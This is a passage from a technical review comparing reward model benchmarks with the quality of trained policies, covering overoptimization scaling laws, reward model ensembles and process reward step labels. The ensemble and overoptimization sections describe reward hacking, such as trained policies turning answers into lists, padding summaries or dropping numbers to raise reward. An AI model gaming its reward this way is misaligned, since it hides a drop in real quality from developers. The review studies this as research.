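
Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small gaps in the table mean little. The best trained policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on the usual Elo scale means voters would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

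Among the metrics that Frick and colleagues calculated from human preferences, pairwise accuracy was the best predictor of these scores. They report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with the scores. They suggest that accuracy predicts better because it checks every pair separately, while a ranking of language models averages over thousands of responses.

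The way they used the scores may also have favoured accuracy. They built each training pair from the order of the scores alone, so a reward model that separated responses by tiny amounts could do as well as one that separated them widely. Low reward variance, which can slow reinforcement learning, therefore could not affect the result.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted Arena scores better than its average accuracy. They put the accuracy scores for six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale. When they replaced each reward model's average with a figure near the bottom of its range, the correlation with Arena scores rose to as much as 0.80. Suppose one reward model is half a standard deviation above average in all six categories, while another is 1.5 above average in five and 2 below in coding. The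 second has the higher average, at 0.92 against 0.5, but its weakness in coding could do more harm. Frick and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. The 0.80 was the highest correlation among the many combinations they tried, so it probably overstates how well the same measure would work on new reward models.

RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the Arena results. Frick and colleagues had selected reward models partly for doing well on RewardBench, so those scores varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The result is a reason for caution about choosing between leading models by their RewardBench scores, but it does not mean that a low score is a good sign.

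### Style and substance in trained policies

Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, used four reward models trained on different preference datasets and the four policies that other researchers had trained with those reward models using PPO. The dataset sizes and training settings were the same.

They first looked at style bias. For the reward models, they measured hard accuracy on chat prompts, which is accuracy when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. For the policies, they measured how much scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of chat answers, fell after a correction for length and formatting. Scores fell less for policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy, though this trend rests on four data points. The trend makes sense, because a policy gains less reward from adding formatting when its reward model doesn't favor it.

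The second comparison covered mathematics, coding and safety. The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Liu and colleagues call the correlation strong in their abstract, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 points, from four reward models in three subjects. These points are not independent, because each reward model accounts for three of them. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding, on the grounds that code usually comes in one style. With such a small sample, this choice could have affected the result.

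Chen and colleagues reported an "accuracy paradox", in which a moderately accurate reward model sometimes trained a better language model than a more accurate one. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites the finding without giving the size of the effect. RewardBench 2's training experiment includes several examples of the paradox, with numbers.

### RewardBench 2 and PPO

Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They scored each policy by its average on nine standard tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3. The best-of-16 column uses a slightly different set of tests, so its figures can be compared with one another but not with those in the PPO column.

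| Language model the reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
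| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
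| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

In the first nine rows, the benchmark score falls from 68.5 to 49.8, while the PPO result stays between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation calculated from these rows is −0.26, or −0.22 without the lowest-scoring reward model. Both correlations are weak enough to be due to chance. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest of the nine.

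Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good. But they reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which may have made the policies look more alike than they were. If one reward model made the policy worse late in training and another did not, comparing the best checkpoints could miss the difference.

The benchmark did identify the spoiled reward models. The worst of them scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from guessing, and training with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Adding the three spoiled models to the first nine raises the correlation from −0.26 to 0.88. Nearly all of that higher correlation comes from reward models that no developer would choose, so it is not good evidence that a few extra benchmark points lead to a better policy.

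### On-policy and off-policy reward models

Malik and colleagues call a reward model on-policy if it started from a language model of the same lineage as the policy, and off-policy if it did not. The terms usually refer instead to whether the current policy wrote the training responses. In the last five rows of the table, the reward model doesn't match the training setup, either because it started from Llama Instruct or because it was trained only on Skywork preference data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data.

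These five scored well on the benchmark but trained weaker policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, compared with about 6 for the first nine. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three spoiled ones, it is −0.72, because among the rest, the mismatched reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the lowest PPO results.

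Malik and colleagues trained four of the reward models with the same learning rate and for one pass through the data, so these four can be compared more closely. The two that started from Tulu and used Tulu preferences led to policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3. Starting from Llama with the same preferences led to 56.4, and starting from Tulu with Skywork preferences led to 58.5. The starting model therefore seems to matter more than the data, though the evidence comes from one policy and a handful of training runs. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker drift penalty.

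The Llama-based reward models were also the best at picking among 16 responses written by the Tulu model from which PPO training began, so they could judge the policy's initial answers well. Their weakness must have come from something that best-of-16 doesn't test, such as the size of the score differences or how well they judged the new kinds of answer that the policy wrote as it changed. Malik and colleagues do not establish the cause.

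Other benchmarks would not have revealed the problem either, since RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's correctness test all gave the three Llama-based models scores at least as high as those of the first nine. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers using PPO to apply the top reward model's training recipe to a language model from their own policy's family, rather than download the top model itself. For best-of-N, they consider the downloaded model a reasonable choice.

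### Process reward models

There is less evidence on process reward models, and it covers only their use in selecting answers and guiding searches. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench scores and best-of-N results, which is within the range for reward models that score whole responses.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues tested six process reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used two policies of about seven billion parameters each, one based on Mistral and the other Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With each policy, they applied the reward models in best-of-N, beam search, and Monte Carlo tree search. Beam search keeps several of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, while Monte Carlo tree search explores many branches and spends more effort on those that look promising. They measured the share of final answers that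 were correct.

Process reward models with higher ProcessBench scores generally did better, but Skywork-PRM-7B, which had middling scores, came first in four of the six combinations of policy and method. One possible reason is that ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, which differs from recognizing solutions that will end up right.

With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing that a middling benchmark score can accompany excellent results than for estimating how often this happens.

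### Comparing the experiments

The table lists the correlations. A dash means that the survey by Liu and colleagues does not give that detail for the cited study.

| Study | Reward models | Policy and method | Measure of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-N | Another reward model | 0.75 (rank) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 (rank) |
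| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 9 matched to the policy | Tulu 3 8B SFT, PPO | Nine standard tests | −0.26 |
| Malik and colleagues | All 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO | 12,190 public votes | 0.77 |
| RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues | 4 | Tulu 2 13B, PPO | Tests in three subjects | 0.55 |
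| Zhou and colleagues, RewardBench and similar | – | Best-of-N | – | −0.4 to 0.4 (rank) |
| Zhou and colleagues, RMB | – | Best-of-N | – | 0 to 0.7 (rank) |
| Zhang and colleagues, ProcessBench | – | Best-of-N | Final answers | 0.52 (rank) |

The two rows for Wen and colleagues give the cleanest comparison of selection with training, because both use the same reward models, policy and prompts. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results, which fits the theory, since best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without a drift penalty, which let the policy move further than most developers would allow.

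Small samples explain some of the remaining spread. If the nine reward models in each experiment were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.95 around Frick and colleagues' 0.77, and from about −0.8 to 0.5 around Malik and colleagues' −0.26. These intervals overlap, so the two experiments may not disagree. Removing one reward model can also change a correlation substantially. In Frick and colleagues' data, the correlation between average accuracy on questions with checkable answers and Arena scores falls from 0.60 to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

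Accuracy also tends to predict results better when the benchmark's labels and the judgments of the policy come from the same source. Wen and colleagues used one reward model for both. Frick and colleagues took their preference labels from Chatbot Arena voters and had voters on the same site judge the policies. Most of their training prompts came from there too. Malik and colleagues instead labelled new prompts and evaluated the policies on existing tests, which is a more demanding check of whether accuracy carries over to other tasks.

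*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, goes further in judging reward models and policies by the same standard. It uses questions from real users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that addressed those points and another that avoided them. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of list to judge the policies' answers, and they report that their benchmark predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than an earlier benchmark of personal preferences. Some of that advantage probably comes from the shared standard. The result is a reason for developers who want personalized answers to use the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict quality judged in other ways.

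It is also unclear how much the benchmark measures personal preference. In the main comparison, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user, yet the best one chose correctly on up to 76% of pairs. They attribute this partly to an overlap between personal wishes and what people generally like. Human raters gave the rejected responses about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, but also rated them lower than the chosen ones for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0). A reward model could therefore do fairly well by picking the more generally helpful answer.

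A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model for any use. Among competent reward models, a higher score is some evidence that a model will select better responses, but the experiments give little reason to expect a lead of a few points to produce a better policy after PPO.

### Predicting the trained policy without training it

If benchmark scores don't show which of several good reward models is best to train with, the developer could run training with each, but this is very expensive. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) proposes a way to preview the result by combining policies the developer has already trained with other rewards.

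The method uses the exact solution to the penalized training objective. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, the best policy for it is

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\;\rho_1^{\alpha_1}\,\rho_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots,$$

where $\rho_k$ is a response's probability under the policy trained on the old reward $k$, divided by its probability under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose one existing policy is four times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response, and another is nine times as likely. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the combined policy is $\sqrt{4} \times \sqrt{9} = 6$ times as likely to write it, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In practice, the system applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation.

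To find the weights, the developer scores a small set of responses with the new reward model. A regression then finds the combination of the existing policies' implicit rewards that best reproduces those scores. Coverage measures how well this combination predicts scores on other responses, and low coverage is a sign that the preview may be unreliable.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method by comparing previews with policies they had trained, mostly from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. For mathematics rewards that combined correctness and length, the preview's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's. For combinations of learned reward models, previews increased reward by 78% to 108% as much as training did. They also combined policies trained with five small Skywork reward models to predict the effect of training with the eight-billion-parameter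 Skywork model. This preview gained as much reward as the policy trained with the larger model, and its output probabilities were closer to that policy's than a second training run's were.

New rewards that are not combinations of the old ones were harder to preview. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a preview as a failure if it achieved less than half of the gain from training and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Three of the 23 previews with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 others. When the existing policies came from DPO instead of reinforcement learning, previews with good coverage often reached a similar reward but gave noticeably different answers.

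A preview is a policy, so a developer can test its answers by any standard, including human judgment, before starting a training run. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how closely previews matched trained policies, but they did not test whether previews correctly rank competing reward models by the quality of the resulting policies, which a developer choosing between them would need to know. The method also requires several policies already trained from the same starting model. It may miss rare flaws in the new reward model, because a flaw that doesn't appear in the small set of scored responses has no effect on the weights. A policy in training could still learn to exploit such a flaw.

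## Overoptimization, and whether ensembles of reward models prevent it

As developers optimize a language model for a learned reward, its true quality usually rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern and fitted curves to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Several later studies, including those on reward model ensembles, use their method.

### The gold-model method

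To avoid the cost of human judgments, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They used each proxy to choose among a policy's answers or to train the policy, and tracked the gold scores of the resulting answers.

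This method measures overoptimization only relative to the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write overlong answers counts as a success. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and what people want the main limitation of their work.

### How far a policy has moved

The curves show the gold score against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-N, no measurement is necessary. Rank every response the policy could write from 0 (lowest reward) to 1 (highest). A random response is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $N$ has rank $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ responses must all rank below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

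$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$ this is $2.773 - 0.938$, or about 1.84 nats. A thousand samples give about 5.9 nats and 60,000 give about 10, so each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model or the prompt, although it is only an upper bound if responses can tie. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after about 400 samples began at around 5 nats.

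### The fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and $R$ the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means a bigger gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the gain wears away sooner.

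The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, choosing from 16 samples gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines more gradually. They warn that its formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where the slope is infinite.

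Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. In the same experiments, penalizing divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, though this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

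### What accuracy before training leaves out

Before training, researchers can test a reward model only on existing responses, often from policies near $d = 0$. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. A larger proxy's advantage therefore widened as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random noise in the scores wastes part of the optimization from the beginning and so lowers $\alpha$. Errors on responses unlike the training data cause most of the later decline and so raise $\beta$. If all errors were noise, as in Wen and colleagues' formula, the true reward would never fall. The gold scores did fall, so such noise can't be the whole explanation. A test on the starting policy's responses would contain few of the responses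 that cause the fall.

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs can still be informative. Gao and colleagues compared each proxy's loss on such pairs with the gold score of the answers it selected from 1,000 samples. Proxies with equal loss tended to do equally well, whether more parameters or more data had lowered the loss, though they call the evidence weak. All these proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, which varied the starting models and preference data, higher reward model accuracy often went with a worse policy. Held-out loss may therefore be a better guide within one family of reward models than across families.

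The curves also plot quality against distance rather than time, so they don't show how reward variance affects a policy's learning speed.

### More data and other training methods

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

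$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt. The best of $n$ normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the comparisons can't support a larger gain than that, however hard a developer optimizes.

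If the amount of data is the limit, the gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, and it raises the KL budget the data can support by about 6.2 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxies, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a formula using $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore shows steeply diminishing returns but barely distinguishes between the two formulas. The tests covered only best-of-N and a reweighting of stored responses that approximates reinforcement learning, leaving actual policy training to future work.

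Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace gold scores. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

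Retraining the reward model on fresh responses helps to a degree. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta d$, and a third round only another $0.41\,\beta d$. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that found this pattern of slower overoptimization and shrinking gains. It also cites work in which generative reward models that reason before judging did better on validation tests, but often lost that advantage when used to train policies.

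### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ models:

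$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{lowest score: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{penalized mean: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The penalized mean is the average of the reward models' scores minus a weight $\lambda$ times their variance.

| Rule | Answer A (3.0, 2.9, 0.2) | Answer B (1.8, 1.7, 1.6) | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.03 | 1.70 | A |
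| Lowest score | 0.20 | 1.60 | B |
| Penalized mean, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.87 | 1.70 | A |
| Penalized mean, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.19 | 1.70 | B |

The penalized mean switches from A to B when $\lambda$ passes about 0.2. B is the better choice if the third model's disagreement about A reflects a real fault that the other two missed. If the third model is wrong, the cautious rules reject a good answer.

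The cautious rules also need all the models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Suppose the third model's scores for this prompt were all 5 higher, at 5.2 for A and 6.6 for B. It would still score B higher by 1.4, and A's mean score would still be higher by 0.33. But the lowest scores would now be 2.9 for A and 1.7 for B, so the rule that uses the lowest score would switch to A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

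### Ensembles and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model method, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They ran the experiment once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models reached final gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies when trained on clean labels, and about 75% higher when trained on noisy ones. Selecting responses by the ensemble's lowest score or penalized mean caused no overoptimization with either kind of label. Selecting by the plain mean caused overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

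Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only with a small drift penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The mean probably did worse than the cautious rules because the policy trained on it moved towards answers that some of the models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalized mean.

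Randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for ensembles because they contain no consistent pattern for all five models to learn, so the models' errors probably differ. But real labelers share habits, such as preferring longer answers, and every model trained on their choices can learn the same habits.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the text each copy was trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

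On held-out preference pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, but also tended to overrate one another's choices. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements. Benchmark accuracy would therefore not have shown how much these reward models differed.

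In best-of-N on the Reddit task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the starting policy's.

| Largest reward models, combined by mean | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Under reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members had different pretraining also gave better results for a given divergence. The judge's score fell during optimization for many single models and some fine-tuning ensembles, but it fell for pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size. However, that judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not been trained on that data.

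The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. This may be because the human data had fewer errors peculiar to one model, which are the errors that cautious rules catch.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the trained policies' answers that the ensembles had failed to prevent. Policies trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the answers from policies trained with the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the chance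 of errors. The members of each ensemble all rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did little to prevent them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

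$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. In a test with judges from several model families, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is rough, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

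Picking the highest-scoring answer makes the remaining error matter more. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the system picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. Under Afrin and Shihab's bound, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most 2.35 with one judge and 1.18 with four independent judges. If the four judges' errors are correlated, so that together they are worth only 1.5 independent judges, it is at most 1.92.

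Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If three models all score an answer 3.0, it may deserve 3.0, or it may deserve 1.0 while all three overrate it by 2. A penalty for disagreement would be zero in both cases because the three scores are identical. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a human judgment.

In their small experiment on real answers, a weak language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school maths problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct solution. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct solution for 12 problems, using either the lowest score or the penalized mean selected one for 13, and the best single judge selected one for 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules. Across all the panels they tested, five judges selected correct solutions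 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. A small trial of DPO training was inconclusive.

### Weight averaging and other cheaper methods

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score each answer, and pretraining a separate language model for each member takes far more. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model that merges several specialized parts, reviews designs that need less computation. One gives a shared language model several output layers, and another adds a small set of trainable weights to it for each member. A study that compared the two found that the added weights protected better against reward hacking. Weight averaging combines the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one model, which takes no more computation to run than any of the originals.

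Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had studied the added-weight and weight-averaging methods only with members that shared their pretraining. These methods therefore lack the variation in pretraining that helped most in the group's own experiments. An averaged model also gives only one score, so a developer can't use disagreement among its components as a warning.

*PIRA* (2025), which proposes another way to make reward models more robust, describes ensembles as giving only "partial robustness". According to the paper, weight averaging makes scores more stable on unfamiliar data, and methods based on uncertainty estimates are often hard to apply. Those estimates may also be poor. Afrin and Shihab report that a 2022 study found disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

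### What the studies measure and what the surveys report

The main ensemble studies evaluate reward models by the answers they lead to. Coste and colleagues give the accuracy of their individual proxies only as a range, 60–75%, and compare the combining rules by gold score. By measuring both accuracy and answer quality, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models of nearly equal accuracy can favour different answers. Afrin and Shihab checked the selected solutions against an answer key. The other two studies measured quality with a model, which in Coste and colleagues' experiments had also supplied the training labels.

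The section on training policies in Zhong and colleagues' survey includes little of this evidence. It lists "ensemble" with three citations among several remedies for unreliable rewards, alongside length control, causal modelling and Bayesian methods. One citation is to the weight-averaging paper, and none is to Coste and colleagues or Eisenstein and colleagues. The section does not explain which ensemble rule to use, how much improvement to expect, or why the members should differ in their pretraining.

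## How process reward models get their step labels

Reward models trained on the same flawed labels tend to make the same errors. Process reward models need a label for every step, and good step labels are especially hard to get because an answer key can only be used to check the final answer. Researchers get step labels from human annotators, sampled continuations, judge models, proof-checking software, and methods that infer step scores from final answers, so the labels don't all measure the same thing.

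### The step-level loss

A process reward model usually learns with the same cross-entropy loss as a correctness classifier, summed over the steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c_t \log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $c_t$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $p_t$ is the model's score after reading the solution up to step $t$. Suppose the model scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and the first three have labels 1, 1 and 0. These three add 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 to the loss. The fourth step builds on a mistake, so its label is debatable. A label of 1 would add 0.11, while a label of 0 would add 2.30, more than three times the total from the other three steps. Many researchers avoid having to choose such labels by training only on steps up to the first error.

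Zheng and colleagues also describe a pairwise version, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to two candidate steps or partial solutions.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K by having people label the steps of solutions that a GPT-4 model had written to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The annotators labeled a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but didn't see a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To join the main phase, in which they stopped at the first negative step, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

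Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model. Each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. In a smaller simulation that used a large reward model instead of annotators, this kind of selection used labels about 2.6 times as efficiently as random selection.

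### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model called a completer. The completer continues a solution several times from a given step, and a program checks each final answer against the key. The share of right answers is a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random samples) of the chance of success from that step. Researchers use this share as a "soft" label or convert it to a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

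Suppose six of eight continuations from step 3 reach the right answer, but none of the eight from step 4 do. Step 3 gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, and step 4 gets 0 for both. Step 3 appears to be correct, and step 4 appears to contain the first error.

A wrong step could score higher than a correct one. Suppose the problem is to find the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, and step 3 wrongly gives their sum as 43. If the completer adds the sides again and gets 42 in six of its eight continuations, the wrong step still scores 0.75. If step 4 then correctly sets up equations for the triangle's corners, but a weak completer never solves them, that step scores 0.

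Chance adds further errors. If a completer succeeds from a correct step 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail about 43% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step will get a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time. Sampling 32 continuations raises the chance of at least one success to 97%, so correct steps are mislabeled less often but wrong steps are mislabeled more often.

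Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time. Adding more continuations made hard labels match less often, because false positives increased, but brought soft labels closer to the human ones. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the test problems gave much worse ones. Wang and colleagues labelled their training data with a 7-billion-parameter completer, and that data also includes harder problems, so those labels may be less accurate.

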